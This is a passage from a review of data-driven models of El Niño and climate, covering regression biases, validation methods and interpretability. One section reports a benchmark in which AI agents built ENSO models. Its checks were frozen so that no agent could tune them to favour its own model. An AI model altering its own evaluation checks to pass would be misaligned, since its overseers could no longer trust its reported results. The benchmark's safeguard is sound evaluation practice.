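The relaxed runs overstate the influence of the other oceans because they give the model information about the future. The other two experiments gave nearly the same forecasts as each other when applied to all eight indices. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra skill, up to 0.2 in correlation, comes from the state of the other oceans at the start of the forecast, and that later feedback between those oceans and ENSO adds little.

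They then attributed parts of individual events to specific causes. According to the model, the Indian Ocean Dipole of autumn 1996 added about 0.4 °C to the El Niño of 1997–98, some 15 months later. The opposite phase in autumn 1997 lowered the temperature by about 0.5 °C and so contributed to the La Niña that followed. Cool water in the North Pacific in spring 1999 helped prolong that La Niña into a second and third year.

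These contributions nearly add up to the total because of the form of the model, so the near match is not evidence that they are real causes. In a linear model, the forecast is a weighted sum of the starting values, so setting one of them to zero removes exactly its share. The sum is only approximate here because the model has a few nonlinear terms.

Each experiment reliably shows what the model would do without an input. Whether the ocean would do the same depends on whether the fitted coefficient represents an influence or only a correlation. Suppose a wind pattern outside the ten variables lowers the dipole index by 1 in autumn and separately warms the Pacific by 0.4 °C a year later. The regression would give the dipole a coefficient of −0.4 for that warming, so setting the dipole to zero would remove 0.4 °C from the forecast, as if the dipole had caused it.

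There are reasons to believe some of these links. Zhao and colleagues say that experiments with larger climate models also found that other oceans improve ENSO forecasts, and researchers have proposed physical mechanisms for several of the indices. The details are less certain. In an earlier statistical model, most of the Indian Ocean's effect on the spring forecast problem came from basin-wide warming, whereas in the extended oscillator it comes from the dipole. Zhao and colleagues say the results differ because the earlier model lacked seasons and nonlinear terms and used decoupled runs.

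Another of their experiments suggests caution in interpreting single coefficients. They fitted the extended oscillator separately to 91 climate model simulations and used each version to forecast the real Pacific. All of them did worse than the version fitted to observations. The researchers then replaced blocks of coefficients with the observed ones:

- Replacing ENSO's internal coefficients improved the ENSO forecasts at all lead times.
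- Replacing the influence of the other oceans on ENSO improved them up to 16 months ahead.
- Replacing ENSO's influence on the other oceans made the ENSO forecasts worse, although it greatly improved the forecasts of other indices such as the Indian Ocean Dipole.

If each coefficient in a fitted model represented a separate process, correcting one should not make the forecast worse. When it does, the coefficients are probably compensating for some of one another's errors.

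### Would El Niño continue without the weather?

Researchers have long disagreed about the sign of the growth rate. If it is negative, ENSO is a damped oscillation that would die out without random winds. If it is positive, ENSO is self-sustained and would continue without them, and its size would depend on some nonlinear process that limits growth. Studies that fit the recharge oscillator to observations have consistently found a negative rate, while some studies that calculate the rate from the average state of the ocean in climate models have found a positive one.

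Weeks and Tziperman tested whether the fitting method can distinguish a damped oscillator from an unstable one. They added two terms to the recharge oscillator's temperature equation, $bT^2$, which favours warm events, and $cT^3$, which limits their size. One version used the damped coefficients above. The other used $R = 0.45$ and $\varepsilon = 0.26$, which give a growth rate of about +0.1 per year, and strong cubic damping. Both versions produced temperatures with a spread and spectrum similar to the observed ones. Weeks and Tziperman simulated each version 100 times, kept 100 years of each run, and fitted the linear equations to the monthly averages, as earlier studies had done with real data.

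The fit wrongly classified all 100 self-sustained runs as damped and gave $R$ the wrong sign in each. In 10,000 further runs with random coefficients, the estimate of $R$ was almost never positive and stayed at around −0.27 per year, however strongly the true oscillation grew.

A linear model of ENSO fitted by regression is almost inevitably damped. With a single variable, the model predicts next month's value as a multiple of this month's. In a long record with steady statistics, the best multiple is the correlation between one month and the next, which cannot exceed 1, so the fitted anomaly can only shrink. A linear fit with several variables is also damped. Apart from sampling error, these studies would have found damping even if ENSO were self-sustained, so their agreement is not evidence that it is damped.

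A nonlinear fit can return a positive rate, but it is biased too. Even when Weeks and Tziperman fitted exactly the equations that had produced the data, the average estimate was positive only when the true rate was above 0.23 per year. The bias disappeared when they used daily data and noise that was uncorrelated from one day to the next. Real winds are correlated from day to day, and no one knows the true equations. When Weeks and Tziperman fitted the wrong nonlinear term, the errors were as large as with the linear fit.

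They conclude that fitted coefficients cannot rule out a self-sustained ENSO. Their results slightly favour damping, since the linear fit to the observed Pacific gives −0.53 per year, about twice the −0.27 typical of their self-sustained runs. But they expect larger errors for real data than for simulations.

Han and colleagues addressed the question using the shape of the temperature distribution. A self-sustained oscillation spends much of its time near its warm and cold extremes, as a pendulum does. A damped oscillation driven by random weather is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the anomalies divided by the square of their variance, measures this difference. It is 1.5 for a sine wave and 3 for a bell curve.

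| Temperatures | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Observed, eastern Pacific, 50-year windows from 1870 to 2020 | 2.8 to 4.8 |
| Self-sustained version of Weeks and Tziperman, average of 1,000 runs | 2.2 |
| Self-sustained versions with a wide range of coefficients, average of 600 runs | 1.9 |

Han and colleagues then searched for the coefficients that best reproduce ENSO. They ran each combination for 30,000 years, cut the run into 50-year pieces, and counted how many pieces matched the observed variance, skewness, kurtosis, seasonal pattern and persistence. The best-scoring combination is damped, with a growth rate of −0.05 per month (−0.6 per year). This is the same rate as in the fit above, although they used a different heat variable and a different method. In the model, La Niña also lasts longer than El Niño (12.2 months against 9.3), but the observed difference is larger (14.1 against 7.0).

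This is better evidence for damping than any regression, but the comparison was uneven. The self-sustained versions in the broad test had cubic damping and constant noise. The winning damped model also had noise that strengthens in warm phases and a term that favours El Niño, both of which can stretch the distribution. The search that found the winner also allowed growing oscillations, but its strongest cubic damping was less than a tenth of that in the self-sustained version of Weeks and Tziperman. The winner was selected partly for its kurtosis, so its realistic kurtosis is not independent support. Han and colleagues have made a simple self-sustained recharge oscillator unlikely, but they did not test the chaotic kind of self-sustained ENSO that Tziperman and others proposed in the 1990s.

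Some fitted models cannot address the question. In *Data-driven Reconstruction of the Phase Dynamics for the El Niño-Southern Oscillation*, Arai and Kawamura (2026) fit equations for where ENSO and the seasons each are in their cycles. The equations have no amplitude, so the oscillation can neither grow nor die out, and they excluded periods when ENSO was weak. They find that ENSO tends to synchronize with the seasons at three years per cycle, while earlier studies found two, so the rhythm found in the same ocean can depend on the method used to extract it.

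### Twelve models built by AI agents

If several explanations fit equally well, independent modellers should arrive at different ones. *SciExam for ENSO*, the test mentioned at the start, comes close to an experiment on this. Zhang and colleagues gave all twelve agents observations from 1980 to 2014 and a copy of Jin's 1997 paper. The agents first turned the raw data into the five monthly variables. They then wrote their own checks for judging a model, and the system froze these so that no agent could later adjust them to suit its model. In the remaining time they built and tuned the model, without ever seeing their scores.

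Hidden programs graded each model from 0 to 1 in three ways:

- For statistics, the model ran freely for 2,300 years. The program compared its temperatures and events with those observed since 1950, including their distribution, seasonal timing and the mix of event types.
- For dynamics, the program gave the model only the two temperatures and used it to reconstruct the thermocline depth, current and wind, then did the reverse. This tests whether the variables depend on one another as they do in the ocean.
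- For prediction, the model forecast the years 2015 to 2024, which the agents had not seen, up to 12 months ahead. A score of zero means no improvement over assuming that today's anomaly will persist.

The total score gives statistics and dynamics a weight of 0.3 each and prediction 0.4. A published five-variable model scored 0.378. It had the highest statistics score of all (0.727) but was weaker on dynamics (0.323) and prediction (0.157), even though its developers had used data from all the test periods. Each agent ran only once, and Zhang and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of about 0.01.

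After the runs, Zhang and colleagues tested which terms produce the asymmetry of ENSO, the tendency of El Niño to be stronger than La Niña. They removed groups of terms from each model, refitted the remaining coefficients to long simulations of the original model, and graded the result again. One explanation for the asymmetry is that the ocean and atmosphere respond nonlinearly, for example if winds react more strongly to warm water than to cold. The other is that the response is linear but the random winds are stronger when the Pacific is warm, which amplifies warm events more than cold ones.

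| Agent's model | Original score | Simplified score | Response after simplification | Noise after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.515 | 0.542 | Linear | Varies with state |
| Kimi K3 | 0.479 | 0.465 | Linear | Varies with state |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.443 | 0.464 | Nonlinear | Independent of state |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.442 | 0.462 | Nonlinear | Independent of state |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.440 | 0.473 | Nonlinear | Independent of state |
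| GPT-5.5 | 0.403 | 0.398 or 0.395 | Either | Either |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.369 | 0.362 | Nonlinear | Independent of state |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.351 | 0.391 | Linear | Varies with state |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.345 | 0.340 | Linear | Varies with state |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.222 | 0.220 | Nonlinear | Varies with state |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.188 | 0.293 | Linear | Independent of state |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.054 | 0.054 | Linear | Independent of state |

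The clearest case is the top model, which originally had seven nonlinear terms, including a feedback that strengthens warm events and cubic terms that limit their size. When Zhang and colleagues deleted all seven, the score rose from 0.515 to 0.542. The simplified model still makes El Niño stronger than La Niña because its noise depends on temperature. Its random forcing of the eastern Pacific is about 6.5 times as strong when the water is 1 °C warmer than normal as when it is 1 °C cooler. Someone reading the original equations would naturally have attributed the asymmetry to the nonlinear feedbacks.

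A term in a good model can thus have a carefully tuned coefficient and a plausible physical meaning and still contribute nothing that the tests can detect. The gain is less important than it looks, because it came mostly from statistics, which rose from 0.715 to 0.810, while dynamics fell from 0.639 to 0.600. Zhang and colleagues also note that the same graders both selected and scored the simplified models, which favours models that happened to score well.

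The deletions do not show that the Pacific responds linearly either. Claude Opus 5's model, like the top one, originally had both nonlinear terms and state-dependent noise. The better simplification of it kept the nonlinear terms and made the noise independent of the state, which raised the score from 0.440 to 0.473. GPT-5.5's model scores almost the same if either the nonlinear terms or the state dependence of the noise is removed.

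Whether a term is needed also depends on what else the model contains. When Zhao and colleagues removed the nonlinear ENSO terms from the extended oscillator, its forecasts became clearly worse, especially for peak height and the quick change from El Niño to La Niña. Their model has no state-dependent noise that could produce the asymmetry between El Niño and La Niña instead.

The scores are a poor measure of asymmetry. For GPT-6 Astra and the two DeepSeek models, removing both ingredients left the scores within the permitted limits but made warm and cold events almost equally strong. Zhang and colleagues needed a separate check to reject those versions. The division of the nine best models into a linear family of four and a nonlinear family of five therefore depends on a requirement that people added after seeing what the scores did not capture.

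The agents' results are also not fully independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that the task never mentioned either explanation, but the language models were probably trained on text about both. They did test whether the top agent relied on memorized observations by replacing the calendar years with neutral labels, and the agent still built a model that scored 0.463.

In another run, the same agent could search the literature. Its best version scored 0.528, against 0.531 for its best version without access, but the equations were very different. Without the literature, the agent had started from the recharge oscillator, found its first attempt unstable, and switched to a dense model in which each of the five variables affects all the others. With the literature, it kept only links that have a known physical pathway. Because such different equations scored practically the same,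 the score cannot establish which links exist in the ocean. Researchers who model the ice ages face the same problem.

### Deriving the oscillator instead of fitting it

Another way to check a small model is to derive it from a larger one, as Lorenz did for convection. Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Rigorous Derivation of Stochastic Conceptual Models for the El Niño-Southern Oscillation*, start with simplified physical equations for the whole equatorial Pacific, covering winds that respond to sea surface temperature, waves that travel east and west along the thermocline, and the surface temperature at each longitude. Random wind bursts over the western Pacific, which are more frequent when the water there is warm, make the simulated El Niños irregular.

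On 56 points along the equator, the three ocean quantities make 168 numbers, and the equations become

$$\frac{d\mathbf{u}}{dt} = M\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{F}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ lists the 168 numbers, $M$ is a fixed matrix and $\mathbf{F}$ is the wind forcing. The eigenvectors of $M$ split the system into patterns that evolve independently, each with its own frequency and decay rate. The two that fade most slowly form a single oscillation, with a period of 4.6 years and a decay time of 1.5 years. The rest fade faster, so Chen and Zhang keep only these two.

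Two patterns need only two numbers, and almost any pair of physical quantities can serve, because each is a weighted sum of the two patterns. Choosing eastern temperature and western thermocline depth gives the recharge oscillator with all its coefficients. One can convert them to yearly rates with the help of the 4.6-year period and compare them with those of the other two studies:

| Origin of the coefficients | Heat variable | $R$ | $\varepsilon$ | Growth rate | Period |
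|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on observations | Whole equator | −1.08 | 0.13 | −0.61 | 3.7 years |
| Search for the most realistic simulations | Western Pacific | 0.36 | 1.56 | −0.60 | 4.1 years |
| Derivation from the larger model | Western Pacific | 0.19 | 1.52 | −0.67 | 4.6 years |

The last two rows agree closely, though Han and colleagues matched statistics of the temperature record and Chen and Zhang worked from wave equations. The derivation also supports Han and colleagues' claim about signs, since the western variable makes both $R$ and $\varepsilon$ positive. It provides support that a good fit alone cannot, because each coefficient follows from a known process in a larger model.

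The small model reproduces the larger one well. Its spectrum and lopsided distribution of eastern Pacific temperature are almost indistinguishable from the larger model's, although it does not capture the waves crossing the basin. The two patterns capture observed temperatures in the eastern Pacific, with correlations above 0.85 at every longitude there, but not in the centre and west. The larger model has no mechanism for El Niño events that peak in the central Pacific.

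The derivation cannot settle either dispute, because Chen and Zhang took a position on both when they chose the larger model. That model's equations are linear and damped, so the small model could not have been self-sustained. The larger model's asymmetry comes from wind bursts that depend on temperature, so it is the same type of model as the AI agents' simplified top model. People also set the larger model's constants, and a realistic period may partly reflect those settings.

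The delayed oscillator, an older explanation than the recharge oscillator, attributes the end of El Niño to ocean waves that return after a delay and does not use a reservoir of warm water. Chen and Zhang derive both as special cases of the same framework. A record that fits the recharge oscillator will therefore often fit the delayed oscillator too, and when it does, the two need not be competing accounts of the ocean.

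## How can one tell whether a learned model has found something real?

The most convincing evidence is that a model correctly predicts the response to a disturbance absent from its training data. Climate records rarely allow this test because nobody can disturb the Pacific experimentally. Researchers therefore rely mostly on weaker checks, each of which rules out one way of being fooled. Passing such a check can leave the mechanism uncertain. For example, the El Niño models built by AI agents all had to forecast ten years that the agents had not seen, and some of the best still represented different mechanisms.

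### Held-out data and their neighbours

Testing a model on held-back data can show that it has found something real only if the model cannot simply fill in the missing values from its training data. In climate records it often can. For example, a series of monthly temperatures might have a correlation of 0.9 between each month and the next, and no other structure. If a few months are hidden at random, averaging the months on either side of each gap recovers about 90 percent of the variance without any knowledge of the climate. The best possible forecast of the same series a year ahead explains only 8 percent.

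According to Vervoort, Kapoor and colleagues, environmental data are especially prone to this kind of leakage between training and test data because samples are sparse in time and space and many variables are correlated. The usual remedy is blocked cross-validation, which holds out whole periods, regions or climate types instead of scattered points.

Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, measured how much the split between training and test data affects the results. They took maize yields from a crop simulation, so they knew which processes had produced the numbers, and trained random forests to predict the yields from 37 climate features. The training data covered 54 years and about 30,000 grid points. They divided these data into 20 parts, trained on 19 and tested on the other, repeating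 this until each part had served as the test. They also set aside six further years and two regions as a final check.

The random forests appeared to explain 82 percent of the variance when tested on randomly chosen parts of the data, but they explained 40 percent in the years and regions set aside for a final check. Blocked tests gave lower and more realistic estimates than random ones. For a second crop simulation, the random tests suggested 62 percent and the final check gave 25 percent.

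The apparent causes also depended on how the data were split. Sweet and colleagues ranked the features by shuffling the values of one feature at a time and measuring how much worse the predictions became. When they split the data at random, sunlight in the third month before sowing ranked fifth of the 37 features. When they grouped the data by climate, so that each test part contained conditions unlike those in the training data, it fell to the bottom third, and sunlight in the third month after sowing ranked fifth. The second ranking is more plausible, since the simulated plants grow by photosynthesis and weather before sowing can affect them only through the soil. The forests were nearly identical in both cases, and only the test data differed. When Sweet and colleagues removed sunlight, temperature and rainfall for the third month before sowing, the forests did slightly better on the years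 and regions set aside.

Splitting the data by year did not reveal the problem. It produced almost the same ranking as splitting at random (a rank correlation of 0.99), probably because the climate changes little from one year to the next, so the test years resembled the training years. Random splitting also gave the most consistent rankings from one part to another, which researchers often interpret as low uncertainty.

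Block tests can also be too strict. A model that only fills gaps between nearby weather stations will always have neighbours to rely on, so a test that removes them underrates it. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2023), in *kNNDM*, describe the choice between random and spatial tests of map accuracy as controversial. For a learned model of El Niño, the harder test is clearly the relevant one, but the observed record has only about a dozen strong events to divide into blocks. Even a perfect score would not answer the objection of Huntingford and colleagues, because no block comes from a climate much warmer than today's.

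### Would random series do as well?

Persistence can also make unrelated series look connected. Chance correlations between two independent 420-month series are typically about 0.05 in size if each month is independent of the last. If each series has a month-to-month correlation of 0.9, the typical size is 0.15, as if there were only 44 months of data. A correlation of 0.3 is then two standard errors from zero instead of six.

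Series of this persistent kind are called red noise. Each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random number:

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

Researchers can test a learned model by generating many sets of red-noise series with the same length, variance and persistence as the observations, but no links between the series, and running the whole fitting procedure on each set. If many of these fits are as accurate as the original one, the original fit is not evidence of a connection. The procedure has to include the search through the library of candidate terms, because each extra term makes a good fit by chance more likely.

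Falasca and Zanna (2026), in *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling*, used such a comparison to decide how far to trust a record of the tropical oceans. They condensed 792 months of sea surface temperature and sea surface height into 20 EOF multipliers and estimated how a change in one multiplier affects another after a given delay. They then calculated how large these effects would appear in unrelated red-noise series of the same length. At long delays, all the estimates from the real ocean lay within three standard deviations of what the noise would produce, so for the rest of the study they used such estimates only for delays of up to 12 months.

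If a model beats red noise, the series are connected in some way. That connection could be a shared cause, so the test cannot determine which variable drives which.

### Recovering a law that is already known

Researchers can also test the method, rather than an individual model, by generating data from known equations and checking whether the algorithm recovers them. SINDy, for example, recovered the seven terms of the Lorenz equations.

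It is not obvious how to score such a test. *ERBench* argues that accuracy within the range of the training data is misleading, as it was for the pendulum in syrup. In its example of a warm object cooling, a polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes matched the data well but predicted that the object would later become colder than the room. A formula found by PySR continued to give sensible predictions.

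One test of a learned formula is how well it predicts data outside the training range. *ERBench* describes this as the right goal, but such data are hard to obtain and do not always separate a right formula from a wrong one. At $x = 1000$, $x^2$ and $x^2 + \log x$ differ by about 7 parts in a million, which slight noise would hide, while at $x = 0.1$ they give 0.01 and −2.29. Extrapolation is therefore a strict test only in the direction where the candidates disagree, which researchers may not know in advance. *ERBench* instead counts how often an algorithm recovers exactly the right formula. It keeps the test formulas secret, so that language models cannot have seen them in training, and varies the sample size and the range of the data.

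Exact recovery has its own drawback for climate science, because a low-order model of El Niño approximates a much larger system and there may be no exact short formula to recover. A simulated test is then most useful when it imitates the real record, including its length, noise and missing variables. Weeks and Tziperman ran a test of this type and showed that linear regression classifies a self-sustained El Niño as damped, an error that no score on the real Pacific could have revealed.

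### Ten balls and a bridge

Simulated data usually lack the flaws of real measurements, but the falling-ball study by de Silva and colleagues used real, flawed measurements of a system where the answer was known. In 2013, people dropped balls from a bridge about 35 metres high in Vancouver and filmed them with a hand-held tablet at 15 frames per second. The analysis used two drops each of a golf ball, a baseball, a tennis ball, a volleyball, two basketballs and four whiffle balls, which are light plastic balls with holes. A typical drop gave about 49 height readings.

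The two forces that matter are gravity, which accelerates every ball downward at 9.8 metres per second squared, and air resistance, which at these speeds slows it roughly in proportion to the square of its velocity. SINDy had to find the acceleration from a library of ten terms, all the products of height $x$ and velocity $v$ up to degree three.

When de Silva and colleagues fitted each ball separately, most of the equations contained a term for height, which has no real influence over 35 metres, and two contained no air resistance at all. They then required all balls to share the same terms, though not the same coefficients. This removed the height term and left a constant and a term in $v$. Some of the results were:

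| Ball | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | $-9.34 + 0.05v$ | $-9.44 - 0.03v$ |
| Baseball | $-8.51 + 0.14v$ | $-7.56 + 0.14v$ |
| Volleyball | $-8.11 - 0.08v$ | $-9.64 - 0.23v$ |
| Blue basketball | $-6.71 + 0.15v$ | $-7.50 + 0.07v$ |
| Whiffle ball | $-9.81 - 0.56v$ | $-9.79 - 0.48v$ |

A falling ball has a negative velocity, so a negative coefficient of $v$ gives an upward push, as air resistance should. The baseball and the basketball have positive coefficients, which would mean that the air pulls them down. The golf ball's coefficient changes sign between drops. The constants, taken as gravitational acceleration, would mean that gravity differs from ball to ball.

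Noise explains part of this. Acceleration is the second derivative of height, and estimating it from three neighbouring frames multiplies errors in the measured heights by about 550, so an error of one centimetre becomes 5.5 metres per second squared, more than half the acceleration due to gravity. De Silva and colleagues smoothed the heights first, but for balls that fell with nearly constant acceleration, such as the golf ball, the effect of air resistance was still not much larger than the likely error in the data.

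None of the equations SINDy learned contained a $v^2$ term for air resistance, although about two thirds of the readings came from speeds at which drag should grow with the square of the velocity. The coefficient of $v^2$ was below 0.08 for every ball, too small to pass the threshold, and lowering the threshold added false terms. The coefficient also generally falls as a ball speeds up, which the polynomials in the library describe poorly. In simulations with realistic drag, SINDy failed to find the $v^2$ term however many measurements it received.

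Forecasts would not have exposed these errors. De Silva and colleagues fitted a model to one drop of each ball and used it to predict the ball's height 2.8 seconds into the other drop. A model with constant acceleration and linear drag predicted clearly better than one with constant acceleration alone, and adding a $v^2$ term did not improve the predictions further. An equation with many terms was only slightly worse over that time, but when they extended the golf ball's fall to 15 seconds, the predicted height diverged to minus infinity.

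Galileo is thought to have rolled balls down ramps because slow motion makes air resistance small. Designing such an experiment requires knowing which disturbance matters, and climate scientists cannot run a similar experiment on the Pacific. They can still look for shared terms by testing whether one equation holds across several simulations or types of flow. Looking for shared terms helped to identify the right terms for the balls, but it did not produce the right constants.

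### Checking a fit against a derivation

When the full equations are known, researchers can derive a small model from them and compare it with the fitted one. Santos Gutiérrez, Lucarini and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced-Order Models for Coupled Dynamical Systems*, did this for empirical model reduction, a layered regression method that climate scientists have long used for El Niño. They used a derivation from Wouters and Lucarini that treats the hidden variables' influence on the observed ones as a weak disturbance. The resulting equation combines the observed variables' own dynamics, random noise and a memory of past states.

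One can write out the memory that the layers of the fitted method create. Suppose that $x$ is observed and $r$ is what the first equation fails to explain:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) + r, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -Dr + Cx + \text{noise}$$

Solving the second equation gives

$$r(t) = e^{-Dt}r(0) + \int_0^t e^{-D(t-s)}\,C\,x(s)\,ds + \text{noise}$$

The rate of change of $x$ therefore depends on past values of $x$, whose influence fades at the rate $D$. Santos Gutiérrez and colleagues proved the converse, that under certain conditions the memory in the derived equation can be rewritten as extra layers of the same kind.

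They then compared numbers in a toy climate model with two slow variables, which were available to the regression, and two fast variables representing weather, which were not. In one version of the model, the weather variables decorrelated ten times faster than in the other.

| | Derived | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Fast weather: decay rates | 20 and 10 | 20.0 and 10.1 |
| Fast weather: noise variances | 0.258 and 0.500 | 0.263 and 0.501 |
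| Slow weather: decay rates | 2 and 1 | 2.10 and 1.12 |
| Slow weather: noise variances | 0.258 and 0.500 | 0.262 and 0.455 |

Both small models also closely reproduced the distributions of the slow variables. The agreement in form is weak evidence, since the regression has layers by design. The decay rates and variances are better evidence, because the regression could have returned other values.

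The coefficients of the slow variables look much worse. Without the weather terms, the true equations are

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -0.25 - 0.2x_1 - x_2 - x_1x_2 + x_2^2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - 0.1x_2 + x_1^2 - x_1x_2$$

and for fast weather the regression gave

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dx_1}{dt} &= -0.31 - 0.51x_1 - 0.07x_2 - 1.01x_1x_2 + 1.00x_2^2 \\
\frac{dx_2}{dt} &= -0.15 + 0.12x_1 + 0.22x_2 + 1.01x_1^2 - 1.00x_1x_2
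\end{aligned}$$

The quadratic terms are right to within about one percent, but the linear ones are far off, and the effect of $x_2$ on itself has the wrong sign. Santos Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute the mismatch to products of slow and fast variables, which the method cannot represent. Most of the mismatch also disappears if we assume the regression used departures from the average state. With averages of −0.32 for $x_1$ and 0.31 for $x_2$, the constants of the true equations become −0.30 and −0.15, and the linear coefficients become −0.51 and −0.06 in the first equation and 0.05 and 0.22 in the second. These two assumed averages reproduce the six fitted coefficients fairly well. This is an inference from the printed coefficients, but if it is correct, the fit recovered the slow dynamics better than it seems, and the sign of a linear term again depended on how the variables were defined.

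A University of Reading press release, *Climate science AI builds genuine understanding of climate system* (2021), drew a much broader conclusion, quoting Lucarini as saying of the method, "It is not an emulator of data." For the toy climate this is fair, since the regression found the decay rates of variables it had never observed. But the conditions were favourable. The link between weather and slow variables was weak, the weather was simple random noise, and the regression had ten million time steps to learn from. The Pacific record has fewer than a thousand months, and no one can write down the Pacific's full equations in a form that allows the same comparison. Chen and Zhang's derivation of the recharge oscillator comes closest, but it starts from a simplified ocean.

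### Pushing the model

A model can reproduce every statistic of a record and still react wrongly when something disturbs it. Suppose that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + by + \text{noise}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + \text{noise}$$

and that only $x$ is on record. As with the jet and the mountains in the study by Harlim and colleagues, reversing the sign of the coupling $b$ leaves all statistics of $x$ unchanged, because it amounts to replacing $y$ with $-y$ and the noise is symmetric. Now apply a steady push that raises $y$ by 1. On average $x$ changes by $+b$ in one version and by $-b$ in the other. No undisturbed record of $x$, however long, could tell a modeller which to expect.

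If the record contains all the variables that matter, natural fluctuations do reveal the reaction to a small push. The result is called the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. For a single variable with a bell-shaped distribution, the average effect of a push fades exactly as the variable's correlation with its own past does. If a temperature has a correlation of 0.5 with its value six months earlier, a push of 1 °C leaves 0.5 °C on average after six months. For several variables the approximate formula is

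$$R_t = C_t\,C_0^{-1}$$

where $C_t$ contains the covariances between the variables now and $t$ months earlier, and $C_0$ those at the same moment. Falasca and Zanna use this as a benchmark. They estimate the response from the undisturbed record, push the learned model in many paired simulations, and compare.

Falasca and Zanna first tested learned models on two systems that they could also perturb directly: the six-variable Charney-DeVore model of the atmosphere with added noise, and a standard Lorenz test case, a ring of 20 variables in a turbulent state. For each system they trained three neural networks on undisturbed data only. The first had no constraints, the second obeyed the energy rule for nonlinear terms, and the third obeyed both the energy rule and a causal constraint. To find the causal constraint, they estimated how strongly each variable responds one time step after a perturbation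 to each of the others. They took a response near zero to mean no direct link, and the training penalized any dependence between those two variables.

In the six-variable system this procedure classified all 30 possible links correctly. In the ring it missed two real links and added a false one, so Falasca and Zanna capped the penalty to let strong evidence in the data override it.

| Test | No constraint | Energy rule | Energy rule and causal links |
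|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems, undisturbed | Right statistics | Right statistics | Right statistics |
| Six variables, small push | Unstable | Good | Better |
| Six variables, strong steady push | Left out | Good | Generally better |
| Twenty variables, small push | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Twenty variables, very strong steady push | Stable, much larger errors | Accurate | Accurate, with better variance |

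The small push was a tenth of a variable's normal variation, and the very strong one was about ten times the normal variation. In the six-variable system, the unconstrained network failed after a push, even though its training error was as small as the other networks' and it had run stably for ten million steps undisturbed. The energy rule prevented this failure. The causal links made a smaller difference, mostly to predictions of how the variance changes. Running a closure inside a climate model, or in a climate 4 degrees warmer, is a similar test.

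For the harder case of the Pacific, Falasca and Zanna fitted the energy-conserving network to 90 percent of their 792 months and left out the causal constraint because the record was too short to identify the causal links. The network reproduced the distribution of El Niño strength and a cycle of two to five years. Its responses agreed closely with the benchmark over three months but only roughly over twelve. The responses had the right signs in the eastern Pacific and the tropical Atlantic, but the network underestimated the influence of the subtropical North Pacific, where fast winds matter, because it doesn't include winds. Adding two layers of memory, built as in empirical model reduction, brought the responses much closer to the benchmark.

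Falasca and Zanna regard this agreement as meaningful because the two estimates come from independent methods. The methods do differ, but both use the same months and the same 20 variables, so a missing cause could bias both estimates in the same way. Falasca and Zanna also added the extra layers because of the earlier mismatch with the benchmark, which makes the improved match a less independent test. The test does not cover the response to global warming, because they removed variations slower than ten years to obtain a steady record.

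They then used the model to estimate what El Niño is most sensitive to over ten years, a period over which the benchmark is too noisy to check the answer. For sea surface temperature, the main regions were the eastern Pacific, the subtropical North Pacific and the tropical Atlantic. For sea surface height, it was the western Pacific, as one would expect from the recharge oscillator. Indian Ocean temperature did not stand out, although Zhao and colleagues had attributed part of the 1997–98 El Niño to it. Their result concerns a single event, whereas the model's estimate sums effects over a decade, in which opposite influences can cancel. Falasca and Zanna suggest that the Indian Ocean may instead act through its subsurface, or that earlier studies may have mistaken a correlation for a cause. They propose to test this by examining the response month by month.

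## When does a fitted equation count as an explanation?

A fitted equation explains a phenomenon when people can connect its terms to processes they know about independently of the fit. Neither good forecasts nor a short formula guarantees this. The ice ages show the problem most clearly, because small models that assume different physical causes reproduce even the dates at which individual ice ages ended.

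### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers who learn equations from data usually say that they want interpretable models, but they mean different things by it. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, reviewed 16 papers on sparse and symbolic regression and found three meanings, which often overlap:

| Meaning | What a reader can do | Papers that use it |
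|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Write the model down in a few familiar terms | 16 |
| Transparency | Foresee what the model gives over a wide range of inputs | 8 |
| Mechanism | Say which physical process each term represents | 2 |

Brunton and colleagues, who introduced SINDy, and Cranmer, who wrote PySR, used only the sparsity meaning. A model can have one of these properties without the others. The linear equations that neural networks learned for global sea surface temperature are short, and the behavior of their solutions is easy to calculate, but no one knows what the variable $z_1$ represents.

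Rowan and Doostan argue that the field treats short equations as if they were understood. In one of their thought experiments, someone pushes on the free end of a beam, measures how far it moves and fits

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$$

where $F$ is the force and $u$ the displacement. With $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the beam bends furthest at a force of 10 and is straight again at a force of 20. An engineer knows that this is absurd, and also recognizes the linear term as ordinary elasticity and the quadratic one as the stiffening of a strongly bent beam. Now let $F$ be hours of study and $u$ a student's test score relative to the average. The formula is just as short, but no one can say what the two terms represent or whether the decline after 10 hours is an artefact. The engineer's prior knowledge made the beam formula readable. It also means that the engineer learned little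 that was fundamentally new from the fit.

Their other example concerns a substance carried along by a fluid. Suppose that sparse regression returns this equation for its concentration $c$, with fitted constants $w$, $D$, $k$ and $m$:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = -w\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial x} + D\,\frac{\partial^2 c}{\partial x^2} + k\,c - m\,c\left|\frac{\partial c}{\partial x}\right|$$

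The first three terms on the right describe transport by the flow, diffusion and a chemical reaction. The last term is just as simple, and in the thought experiment the equation predicts new data, but the term matches no known process. Rowan and Doostan contrast this with a long published formula, full of nested logarithms and exponentials, for the energy stored in a stretched material. Hardly anyone could predict the formula's values by looking at it, but its meaning is clear because the theory of materials specifies what stored energy is and what it does.

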